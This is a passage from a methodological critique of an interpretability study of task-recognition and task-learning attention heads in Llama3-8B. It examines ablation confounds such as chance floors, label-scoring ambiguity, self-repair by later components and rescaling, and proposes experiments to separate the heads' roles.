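This floor is expected under Yang and colleagues' own definitions, by which a model without task learning should guess among the labels. Scrambling the texts is meant to make the intact model guess, and removing the TL heads is meant to do the same. If both work as intended, the model with scrambled texts is already guessing before the ablation and still guesses afterward.

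An ablation can also produce an interaction when accuracy stays above the floor. If the ablation halves the model's accuracy above a chance level of 0.40, accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.55 on normal prompts and from 0.42 to 0.41 on scrambled ones. $I$ is then 0.14, although the ablation removed the same fraction of above-chance accuracy in both cases.

The intact model may, however, do better than chance on scrambled prompts, because it still has the prior mapping. If accuracy were 0.60 both with and without the TL heads, the floor would not explain the null result. The result would then be more informative than Yang and colleagues claim, because it would show that the model can apply its prior mapping without those heads. The meaning of the null result therefore depends on the intact model's accuracy on scrambled prompts, which should be reported for each dataset because the prior mapping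 may be much more useful for film reviews than for TREC's question types.

The floor at chance does not affect the result for the TR heads. A model that guesses among the labels should score no lower than chance, but one that stops answering with labels can fall to zero. Ablating the TR heads does severe damage on scrambled prompts, which shows that they still matter when the demonstration texts are unreadable. That fits a role in recognising labels, since the labels are intact.

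Accuracy is still a poor measure of the interaction for these heads. Suppose removing them lowers the TR ratio from 1.00 to 0.20 on both kinds of prompt but doesn't change how the model chooses among the labels. Accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.14 on normal prompts and from 0.42 to 0.084 on scrambled ones. The interaction calculated from accuracy is therefore 0.22, even though removing the heads had the same effect on the TR ratio in both cases. Calculating $I$ from the TR ratio gives the correct value of zero. For the same reason, the interaction for TL heads should use forced-choice accuracy ($F$) or the correct-label margin.

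### Ways around the floor

Logit margins can reveal a preference that accuracy misses. Suppose that on scrambled prompts the logit of "positive" is higher than that of "negative" by 4 for favourable reviews and by 2 for unfavourable ones. The model always ranks "positive" first, so with equal numbers of each kind of review, $F$ is 0.50. But the average correct-label margin is (4 − 2)/2 = 1, because the model favours "positive" more strongly when it is correct. If removing the TL heads changed the lead of "positive" to 3 for every review, $F$ would stay at 0.50 but the average margin would fall to zero.

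This only helps if the intact model retains some information about the right label. If its choice is unrelated to the query and the labels are balanced, the average margin is already about zero, so there is nothing left to reduce by removing more heads.

Chance accuracy is lower on tasks with many labels. An accuracy of 0.42 is close to chance for the seven datasets together, but it would be 25 points above chance for TREC alone, which has six labels. With 20 labels, chance is 5%. Here too, the model has to retain some ability after the scrambling, and the prompt needs more than eight demonstrations to show all 20 labels.

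Scrambling only some of the demonstrations is probably the most useful remedy, because it keeps the intact model well above chance. The table shows a hypothetical two-label task on which the prior mapping alone gives 0.60 accuracy. It compares an ablation that stops the model from learning from the demonstrations with one that removes two thirds of the accuracy above chance, whatever its source.

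| Scrambled demonstrations, out of 8 | Intact model | No learning from demonstrations | Unspecific damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

An ablation that removes task learning and one that causes unspecific damage look identical on normal prompts. As more demonstrations are scrambled, accuracy stays level after the first ablation, because the model no longer uses the demonstrated mapping, but keeps falling after the second. The shape of this curve distinguishes the two ablations. A positive interaction does not, because both ablations reduce accuracy less on fully scrambled prompts than on normal ones.

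To measure the effect of unspecific damage in a real model, an experimenter can remove random heads until $F$ on normal prompts falls as far as it does without the TL heads, then test the model on scrambled prompts with the same random heads removed. Removing only as many random heads as TL heads might lower $F$ on normal prompts too little to show whether scrambling shrinks the drop. Removing fewer TL heads also helps. If removing 3% already reduces performance on normal prompts to chance, removing 1% may leave it far enough above chance for the curves to separate.

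### Digits and the generality of TR heads

When digits replaced the label words, removing the TR heads had little effect on accuracy, even though accuracy had room to fall. Removing the TL heads lowered it about as much as on normal prompts, so the intact model must often have answered with the right digit. If removing the TR heads had stopped the model from answering with digits, accuracy would have dropped.

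Yang and colleagues' explanation is that changing the label set nullifies the original recognition function. But a prompt with digit labels still requires recognition, so their prediction follows only if the task recognition (TR) heads specifically recognise "positive" and "negative", or similar labels.

That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion elsewhere that TR heads are "task-invariant mechanistic foundations for recognizing label spaces". They support this conclusion with the overlap between datasets and with transfer. For example, the TR ratio on "true" and "false" collapsed after they removed heads chosen on film reviews. If heads chosen for "positive" and "negative" also serve "true" and "false", we might expect them to serve "0" and "1" too.

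The heads may be general across words but not across all tokens, which would reconcile the findings. For example, they might promote words that express a judgement, while other heads promote digits. The heads would then be neither task-invariant nor tied to a single label set.

The heads may also contribute to recognising digits, but the prompt may give the model enough other cues to do so without them. Each digit recurs in the demonstrations, and for SNLI, RTE and CB the template also lists the allowed digits in the query. If ablating the TR heads lowered the TR ratio on the other four datasets but not on these three, the list would probably explain the difference.

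The interpretation also depends on which heads Yang and colleagues removed. They chose heads separately for each dataset, but do not say whether they scored the heads again after replacing the word labels with digits. If they didn't, they removed heads chosen using word labels while the model was reading digit labels. If they did rescore, they removed the heads that wrote most strongly along the digits' unembeddings, and the model still answered with digits.

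Scoring heads on both kinds of prompt, then removing each resulting list of heads on both, would decide the question. The table shows the expected effect on the TR ratio, which is calculated using the labels in each prompt.

| Heads chosen on | Labels in the prompt | If different heads serve words and digits | If the same heads serve both | If the same heads serve both, but digits have other support |
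|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Words | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Words | Digits | Holds | Falls | Holds |
| Digits | Digits | Falls | Falls | Holds |
| Digits | Words | Holds | Falls | Falls |

The published result belongs in one of the two rows where the prompt uses digits. In either row, it is evidence against the idea that the model needs the same TR heads for every label set. If Yang and colleagues scored the heads again, it is also evidence against the idea that the model has separate heads for digits, unless TSLA failed to find them.

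If they did not score the heads again, their result would also be good evidence that removing the TR heads does not cause general damage, though they do not mention this. One worry is that the score favours heads with large outputs, whose removal might disrupt any task. Here the same heads would be missing and most of the text would be the same, yet the model would still classify it with little loss. This would be better evidence than a random control because it involves the TR heads themselves.

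A graded series of labels would show how far the effect of removing the heads generalises. After removing heads chosen on "positive" and "negative", an experimenter could test "favourable" and "unfavourable", then unrelated words such as "carpet" and "window", then "zero" and "one", then "0" and "1". If the TR ratio collapses for "zero" and "one" but not for "0" and "1", the heads distinguish words from digits. If it recovers once the labels stop expressing a judgement, the meaning of the labels matters more than the type of token.

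### Flipped labels and the missing scoring rule

With flipped labels, an answer can agree with the demonstrations or with the original labels, but in a two-label task not with both. So "accuracy rises" has two opposite meanings, depending on which labels count as correct. Suppose every answer is a label and removing the TL heads reduces the model to guessing:

| What the TL heads supported | Accuracy against the original labels | Accuracy against the flipped labels |
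|---|---|---|
| The flipped mapping in the demonstrations | 0.35 → 0.50 | 0.65 → 0.50 |
| The prior mapping | 0.65 → 0.50 | 0.35 → 0.50 |

If Yang and colleagues scored answers against the original labels, the rise means the TL heads had been steering the model towards the flipped mapping, as heads that learn from demonstrations should. If they scored against the flipped labels, the heads had been promoting the prior mapping, which would be close to the opposite of task learning as they define it.

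The paper does not say whether Yang and colleagues scored answers against the original or the flipped labels, and the indirect evidence conflicts. They based their alterations partly on those of Wei and colleagues, who scored flipped prompts against the original labels. But Yang and colleagues justify their prediction by saying that flipping invalidates the original mapping "captured by TL heads". This suggests that these heads keep promoting the original labels, in which case removing the heads would raise accuracy only if the flipped labels counted as correct.

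Yang and colleagues probably chose the heads using normal prompts rather than flipped ones. In TSLA, a high TL score means that a head raises the correct label above the others on the prompts used for scoring. If they had scored heads on flipped prompts, and had counted the same labels as correct when measuring accuracy, removing the top heads should have lowered accuracy, barring unexpected effects in later layers. Instead, accuracy rose. If they also used normal prompts to choose heads for the digit test, the heads they removed there were chosen on words rather than digits.

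A rise is also weaker evidence than it looks, because any disturbance that makes the model guess among the labels will raise an accuracy that starts below chance. A rise does rule out damage that mainly makes the model answer with something other than a label, since that would have lowered accuracy, as removing the TR heads did. Accuracy would have to rise above chance to show that the heads supported a particular mapping. Suppose the intact model agrees with the original labels on 35% of queries and the ablated model on 60%. Guessing cannot explain this change, so the prior mapping must have taken over once the model lost the heads that supported the flipped one.

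Both scores come from the same answers, so reporting both requires no additional experiments. In SNLI, CB and TREC, the model can answer with a label that fits neither mapping, and a large increase in such answers would suggest that it is guessing.

### What TL heads might carry

Together, the four kinds of prompt restrict what the TL heads can be doing. A head might carry only the mapping learned from the demonstrations or only the prior mapping. It might also carry the content of the query, such as whether a review is favourable, which the model needs for either mapping. Yang and colleagues describe TL heads as matching the query's meaning to a label, which is closest to this last possibility.

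| What the heads carry | Normal | Scrambled | Digits | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mapping | Accuracy falls to what the prior mapping achieves | No effect | Falls to chance | Rises against the original labels |
| Prior mapping | Falls to what learning achieves | Falls, unless already at chance | No effect | Rises against the flipped labels |
| Content of the query | Falls to chance | Falls, unless already at chance | Falls to chance | Moves towards chance under either scoring |

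The result with digits suggests that the prior mapping is not the whole explanation. Pre-training gives the model little basis for labelling a favourable review "1", yet removing the TL heads did about as much damage as it did with words. This evidence is not conclusive, because Yang and colleagues never swapped the digits, so a little of the prior mapping may have remained in the film reviews.

The reported results fit the TL heads carrying either the learned mapping or the content of the query. The intact model's accuracy on scrambled prompts would again help to choose between these explanations. If that accuracy was well above chance and stayed there without the TL heads, the model could still read the query without them, which favours the learned mapping. If the intact model was at chance, the scrambled result fits either explanation.

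TL heads attend to the query, but they may still be using information from the demonstrations, because earlier heads may have carried it to the query's tokens. To test this, an experimenter can block attention from the query's tokens to the demonstrations while leaving the final token's attention intact. If a TL head normally reverses its preference when the labels are flipped but stops doing so when this attention is blocked, it was getting the learned mapping from the query's tokens.

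That reversal can be measured without removing anything. Let $g_{\text{normal}}$ be a head's contribution to the logit of "positive" minus that of "negative" on a normal prompt, and $g_{\text{flipped}}$ its contribution for the same query after flipped demonstrations. If the prior mapping and the demonstrations make separate contributions that add together, then

$$p = \frac{g_{\text{normal}} + g_{\text{flipped}}}{2} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{g_{\text{normal}} - g_{\text{flipped}}}{2}$$

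where $p$ is the part that stays the same when the labels are flipped and $d$ is the part that reverses. A head that contributes 3 on the normal prompt and −1 on the flipped one has $p = 1$ and $d = 2$, so for that query it relies more on the demonstrations than on the prior mapping. The estimate is biased if the model learns a flipped mapping less readily than a familiar one, because the shortfall is counted as part of $p$.

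### A test with invented categories

Invented categories avoid this bias because the prior mapping favours neither assignment of labels. An experimenter could invent two kinds of animal, one with striped fur and a short tail and the other with spotted fur and a long tail, and describe individual animals in short sentences. In half of the prompts, "K" means the striped kind and "M" means the spotted kind, and in the other half the labels are swapped. Each query appears under both assignments.

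The model cannot have learned which letter goes with which animal during pre-training, and a general preference for one letter cancels out over the two assignments, so any accuracy above chance must come from the demonstrations. The descriptions should vary in wording ("dark bands across its back" as well as "striped") so that the model cannot succeed just by finding a demonstration that shares a word with the query.

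When Pan and colleagues used abstract labels, accuracy improved less with model size on natural language inference, where the model judges whether one statement follows from another, than on sentiment analysis. Smaller models' accuracy changed little with the number of demonstrations. Three of Yang and colleagues' seven datasets involve inference. The invented categories need to be easy enough for the intact model to score far above chance, or ablation will again have little room to lower accuracy.

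A complementary task should depend only on the prior mapping. Classifying film reviews without demonstrations is suitable, provided the experimenter uses $F$. Otherwise, the model may not answer with a label. The experimenter then chooses one list of TL heads using the invented categories and another using the reviews without demonstrations, and removes each list on both tasks with new prompts.

If each list matters only for its own task, different heads carry the learned and prior mappings, and only the heads chosen on the invented categories should be called "task learning" heads. If removing either list lowers $F$ on both tasks, the heads probably do something that both mappings need. This shared step is more likely to come after the model reads the query, when it turns its conclusion about the text into a preference for one label. Reading the query is unlikely to be the shared step, because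 one query describes an animal and the other a film.

The experimenter can also run the same two tasks after removing Yang and colleagues' original TL heads, which were chosen on normal film reviews. A large drop on the invented categories would show that these heads help the model learn new mappings. A null result would be harder to interpret, because TL heads vary between datasets and those chosen on film reviews may be specific to sentiment. In that case, the experimenter could keep the film reviews but label them "K" and "M", again swapping the letters in half of the prompts. If removing the heads still had no effect on $F$ but lowered it on reviews without demonstrations, the heads would be carrying the prior mapping.

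## Compensation by other parts of the model and damage downstream

Ablating a head can mislead an experimenter in two opposite ways because later heads and MLPs respond to the change. If they compensate for the missing head, a head that matters appears unimportant. The opposite error occurs when later components depend on the head's output, because the head then appears to perform a function that those components carry out using its output.

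Either error could change the conclusion about separate control. If control is separate, removing the TL heads should lower forced-choice accuracy ($F$) and leave the TR ratio ($R$) unchanged. But damage downstream could lower $R$ even if the TL heads don't contribute to recognition, and compensation could keep $F$ high even if they normally contribute most to choosing the answer.

### Direct and total effects

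McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use two measures from the theory of causal inference. The total effect of an ablation is the change in the output when all later components respond to it. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps the output it had in the intact model. What remains is the indirect effect, which passes through later components. Suppose three heads have these effects on the correct-label margin:

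| Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −3 | The head's own contribution disappeared |
| −3 | +3 | 0 | Later components cancelled the loss |
| 0 | −3 | −3 | Later components lacked an input |

Removing a component should also disrupt the components that depend on it, so its total effect would presumably be larger than its direct effect. McGrath and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla type. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured the logit of the model's original top answer.

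In most layers and on most prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. At middle layers, later components restored about 70% of the lost logit. But early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effects, as expected if they mainly supply input to later layers.

### How later components make up for a loss

Backup heads are one way a model compensates for removed heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed these heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name did so instead.

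*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) suggests a reason why backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes copy names in an intact model too. They also start copying when given the hidden state that the name movers normally read. Both groups may therefore respond to the same signal that a name is needed, which the name movers remove once they have supplied one. Similarly, a backup TL head could raise the correct label only if no earlier head has done so.

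Wang and colleagues' model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and they suspected that this had produced the backup heads. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than usual.

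Later layers can also compensate by no longer opposing a signal. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Removing the earlier component directly lowers the logit by $x$, but the later component then stops subtracting, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. They traced some of this compensation to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, a single one of the 11,008 neurons in the final MLP often compensated for 10% of the direct effect lost by removing a late head.

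In the intact model, a head with a backup supplies the answer, even though the model could produce the answer without it. If later layers mostly cancel a head's signal, that head has little effect on the answer even in the intact model. Total effects are small in both cases, so they cannot distinguish a replaceable head from an ineffective one.

The balance between the two mechanisms may depend on depth. In McGrath and colleagues' model, later attention layers compensated more after early ablations. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs that had been lowering the logit of the top answer. If Llama3-8B behaves similarly, backup heads are a bigger concern for TL heads, whose average layer is 16.9, and weaker opposition from MLPs is a bigger concern for TR heads, whose average layer is 26.2.

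Newer work suggests that layers routinely oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's outputs in five of seven model families, including Llama 3. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. When they removed a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer could switch from opposing that output to reinforcing it. They caution that such a large intervention puts the model in an unnatural state, and that the reinforcement may have a separate cause.

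These results concern whole layers, but they raise a problem for scoring TL heads. Reversal is strong in most layers around layer 17 of 32. TSLA scores a head's output, so it may give a high score to a contribution that the next layer removes.

### Compensation from rescaling

The remaining mechanism involves no other head or MLP. Before computing logits, the model divides the final hidden state by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the hidden state, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution to the logits grows. If $S$ is the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it, and no later component responds, Rushing and Nanda show that the logit of a token changes by

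$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

where $z$ is the original logit and $\Delta D$ is the direct effect of the ablation at the original scale.

Suppose the logits are 10 for "positive", 8 for "negative" and 6 for "the", and we remove a head that added 1 to "positive". Without rescaling, the logits would be 9, 8 and 6. If $S/S'$ is 1.1, they become 9.9, 8.8 and 6.6. The lead of "positive" over "negative" has fallen by 0.9, from 2 to 1.1, which is close to the fall of 1 we would expect with no compensation. But the logit of "positive" has fallen by only 0.1, which makes it look as if the model has compensated for 90% of the loss.

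In Llama models, the final rescaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, so it cannot change their order. It therefore does not affect $R$, $F$ or accuracy, but it does affect logit margins. Experimenters who use margins should keep the divisor at its value in the intact model.

Rushing and Nanda measured the divisor for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 98.75% when they replaced it with its mean, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Across several models, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they consider this figure only a rough indication. In some cases, zeroing a head that promoted the correct token raised that token's logit. This is another reason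 to repeat any result from zero ablation with a different replacement.

### How much compensation to expect

McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers, which is more drastic than removing single heads, so Rushing and Nanda removed heads one at a time, using a million tokens of ordinary text for the smaller models. They define self-repair as the total effect of removing a head minus the direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

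Researchers have found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, especially for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. For the same head, later components might restore little of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. An average effect near zero can therefore hide harm on some prompts and improvement on others, so experimenters should report how the effects are distributed.

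Some heads may have no backups. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that models don't seem to compensate for the removal of induction heads and previous-token heads. Many TR heads are also induction heads, which may be one reason removing TR heads does so much damage.

The main ablation results rule out complete compensation for either group of heads, but compensation could still explain some null results. For example, backup heads might explain why Yang and colleagues found that removing the antonym TL heads hardly affected the naming of capitals.

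### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose the rest of the model gives a logit of 5 to both "positive" and "negative". Head X, in layer 16, adds 3 to the correct label. Head Y, in layer 20, does the same, but only if the correct label is not already ahead. On a favourable review:

| Heads removed | X adds | Y adds | "positive" | "negative" | $F$ over many reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 100% |
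| X | – | 3 | 8 | 5 | 100% |
| Y | 3 | – | 8 | 5 | 100% |
| X and Y | – | – | 5 | 5 | 50% |

Ablating either head alone makes that head appear to do nothing, but ablating both eliminates the model's ability to choose. Measuring direct effects identifies head X but misses head Y, because Y adds nothing in the intact model. TSLA would miss Y for the same reason, so removing the TL heads would leave Y in place, and Y could then compensate for their loss.

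To search for heads like Y, an experimenter can remove the TL heads, rescore the remaining heads in the ablated model, and remove those whose contribution to the correct-label margin has grown. If $F$ then falls much further, backup heads had been compensating for part of the loss of the TL heads. Each round should include matched random heads as a control.

Most heads are probably not spare copies of others. In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) trained a gate for each head to find out how many heads a model could do without when translating, and they could switch off only about 10%. A head that is too useful to switch off permanently can still have a partial backup.

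### What TL heads may supply to TR heads

In Llama3-8B, the top TL heads are on average about nine layers earlier than the top TR heads. The order is the same in the other five models that Yang and colleagues tested, with gaps ranging from 5.8 layers in Qwen2-7B to 10.6 in Yi-34B. Removing the TL heads therefore changes the input to most TR heads, while removing the TR heads changes the input only to the TL heads that come after them.

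This asymmetry affects how to interpret unwanted damage. The slight fall in $R$ without the TL heads might mean that these heads contribute to recognition themselves, or that the TR heads work less well without their output. If $F$ falls when the TR heads are removed, lost input to the TL heads is a less plausible explanation, because most TL heads come earlier in the model. More likely, the TR heads contribute to the choice themselves or provide input that late MLPs need for it.

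Damage downstream could also account for part of the fall in accuracy without the TL heads. A head with a high TL score may add almost nothing to the correct-label margin. Removing it could still lower accuracy a lot if, for example, it also passed later heads the information that the review was favourable. Its removal would show that the model needs this information, but other heads would be turning it into a choice of label.

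### Why the choice appears before the label set

The order of the heads suggests that a model learns a task before it has recognised it, and Yang and colleagues ask how this is possible. They answer that, under their logit definitions, the two functions need not happen together, because the correct label can rise above the other labels while all of them are still far below unrelated words. The layer-by-layer margins follow this order in all six models.

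This resolves the paradox under their definitions, but it doesn't show that the model lacks information about the task in early layers. Suppose the logits at layer 12 are 2 for "positive", 1 for "negative" and 6 for "the". The hidden state might already encode that the answer should be a sentiment label, in a direction that doesn't affect the logits until later heads convert it. Recognition would then have begun much earlier than the label-set margin suggests.

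The early lead of the correct label might also come mostly from the prior mapping, since words like "happily" could favour "positive" over "negative" without any learning from demonstrations. Measuring the margin again with flipped demonstrations would test this. If the original label still took the lead after a few layers and the flipped label overtook it only later, the early lead would reflect the prior mapping, and learning would occur in layers closer to recognition.

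The explanation also fits poorly with Yang and colleagues' proposal, based on their steering results, that task learning depends on task recognition. The choice could still depend on earlier information about which labels are allowed, but this would be recognition in a different sense from their logit definition.

### A different definition, a different location

Sia and colleagues place "task recognition" much earlier. They gave models five example translations, then blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. If a model could still translate, it must already have moved the necessary information out of the examples. They call the layer where performance levels off the "task recognition point".

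In Llama3.1-8B, this point was around layer 16 of 32 for English-to-French translation and around layer 13 for French-to-English. Performance rose from almost nothing to nearly its maximum within a few layers. The point was later in GPT-Neo, at about layer 25 of 32. The TR heads that Yang and colleagues identified in Llama3.1-8B are at layer 26.1 on average, at least ten layers after the point that Sia and colleagues found in the same model.

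The two results are compatible because they locate different events. Sia and colleagues find where the model no longer needs to attend to the examples, while Yang and colleagues find heads that write strongly along the labels' unembeddings. A model could gather information about the task by layer 16 and turn it into high logits for the allowed answers at layer 26. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) instead measures how well a representation taken from a given layer makes the model do the task without demonstrations. By this measure too, the model extracts task information from the demonstrations during an earlier stage.

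Blocking attention to the demonstrations after layer 16 might harm classification even if it leaves translation intact. Late heads can copy classification labels from the demonstrations, but the French words needed for a translation usually don't occur there.

Sia and colleagues' definition also doesn't separate recognition from learning. In classification, the model would need to extract both the label set and the mapping before it could perform the task without the demonstrations. A single performance score would show only the point at which it had both.

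Measuring $R$ and $F$ separately would show whether the model extracts the two kinds of information from the demonstrations at different layers. An experimenter could label film reviews "K" and "M", again swapping the letters in half the prompts, and block attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer onward, repeating the test for each starting layer. If $F$ levelled off when the block began at layer 15, but $R$ only when it began at layer 25, the model would have finished extracting the mapping well before the label set. That would favour separate routes, and so make separate control more plausible. If both levelled off at the same layer, a single transfer might carry both kinds of information. This would count against separate routes, but not conclusively, since different heads in that layer could still carry them.

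### Holding later components at their normal values

To test whether damage passes through the TR heads, an experimenter can remove the TL heads while fixing the TR heads' outputs at their values from the intact model on the same prompt. All other components respond freely. The experimenter then compares the result with that of an ordinary removal of the TL heads, in which the TR heads also respond.

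| Measure, with the TR heads held at normal | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| $R$ | Recovers | The TL heads had affected recognition through the TR heads |
| $R$ | Stays lower | The TL heads support the label set by another route |
| $F$ | Stays near chance | The TL heads' effect on the choice mostly bypasses the TR heads |
| $F$ | Recovers | The TR heads help to deliver the choice |

The best result for separate control would be that $R$ never fell and $F$ stayed near chance. If $R$ fell but recovered when the TR heads kept their normal outputs, the heads could still be specialised, but just removing the TL heads would not give clean control. Recovery of $F$ would weaken the claim more, because it would mean that the TR heads' normal outputs contain enough information to choose the correct label, and so carry more than the label set.

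In the reverse test, the experimenter removes the TR heads and measures the correct-label margin and $F$, once with all later components free to respond and once with all of them held at their normal values. The second measurement gives the direct effect.

| Choice among labels, later components held | Choice among labels, later components free | Bearing on separate control |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Favours it |
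| Damaged | Damaged | Counts against it, because the TR heads contribute to the choice themselves |
| Intact | Damaged | Counts against it, because later components need the TR heads' output to choose |
| Damaged | Intact | Allows it in practice, but compensation may be hiding a shared function |

In the last case, the experimenter can still disturb recognition without disturbing the choice, as separate control requires. But the result would not show that the TR heads are specialised, and it might not hold on prompts where compensation fails.

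Holding components at their normal values can itself cause damage. Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct-label margin, a later MLP subtracts 2.1 in response, and the rest of the model adds 1, for a margin of 1.9. If we remove the head and let the MLP respond, the margin falls to 1. If we instead hold the MLP at its normal value, it still subtracts 2.1 even though the head no longer adds 3. The margin falls to −1.1, so the wrong label scores higher than the correct one. A large direct effect is therefore not enough to show that a head was important.

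Comparing how each later component changes helps separate the explanations. A backup head that had added little to the margin would now add a lot, while an MLP that had opposed the missing head would subtract less. Wang and colleagues' path patching makes the test more specific by replacing a head's output only along chosen routes, such as its route to the TR heads, while the rest of the model receives the head's normal output.

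### Removing both groups

Yang and colleagues removed the TR heads and the TL heads separately. The joint removal that a test of independence requires would also show whether either group makes up for the other or depends on it. If $M$ is the correct-label margin, the departure from additivity is

$$J = M_{-\text{TR},-\text{TL}} - M_{-\text{TR}} - M_{-\text{TL}} + M_0$$

When $J$ is zero, removing both groups does as much damage as the two separate ablations added together. The table shows four possibilities for a model with an intact margin of 4.

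| Role in the choice among labels | Without TR heads | Without TL heads | Without both | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the TL heads contribute | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both groups contribute separately | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Either group is enough | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| The TL heads work through the TR heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Only the first row favours separate control. A $J$ of zero is not enough evidence for it, because the effects in the second row are just as additive even though removing the TR heads takes away more than a third of the margin. The experimenter also has to check that removing the TR heads leaves the margin unchanged. A clearly negative $J$ would mean that one group compensates when the other is removed. The published fall in accuracy rules out the extreme case in the third row, but the TR heads might still compensate for part of the loss when the TL heads are removed.

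A positive $J$ suggests that the groups work in sequence, but simpler explanations need to be excluded. If a head is on both lists, the loss from ablating it appears in both single ablations but only once in the joint ablation. Leaving shared heads out of both groups, or treating them as a third group, avoids this double counting. General damage can also make $J$ positive if a single ablation already brings the average margin close to zero. This is less likely when ablating the top 1% of each list than the top 3%.

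Rescaling can also make the effects non-additive. Suppose removing the TR heads lowers a margin of 4 by 1, removing the TL heads lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 3. Then $J$ should be zero. But if rescaling multiplies the remaining margin by 1.1 after each single ablation and by 1.2 after the joint one, the margins become 3.3, 2.2 and 1.2, and $J$ is −0.3. An experimenter could mistake this for mild compensation unless they hold the final divisor at its normal value.

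The same test applies to recognition. If control is separate, removing the TR heads should lower the label set's lead, removing the TL heads should leave it unchanged, and removing both should do no more harm than removing the TR heads alone. The label-set margin is unsuitable for calculating $J$ here because it compares the highest-logit label with the highest-logit token outside the set, and either token may change between conditions. The average logit of the labels minus the average logit of a fixed sample of other tokens avoids this problem. The experimenter should still report $R$, because the average can change without pushing any answer out of the label set.

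Removing the TR and TL heads together ablates about 60 heads in Llama3-8B, so $J$ also needs a control. Removing two matched random groups, separately and then together, shows how much departure from additivity to expect from the size of the ablation alone. $J$ would be evidence of a particular relationship between the TR and TL heads only if it were well outside the range for many such pairs.
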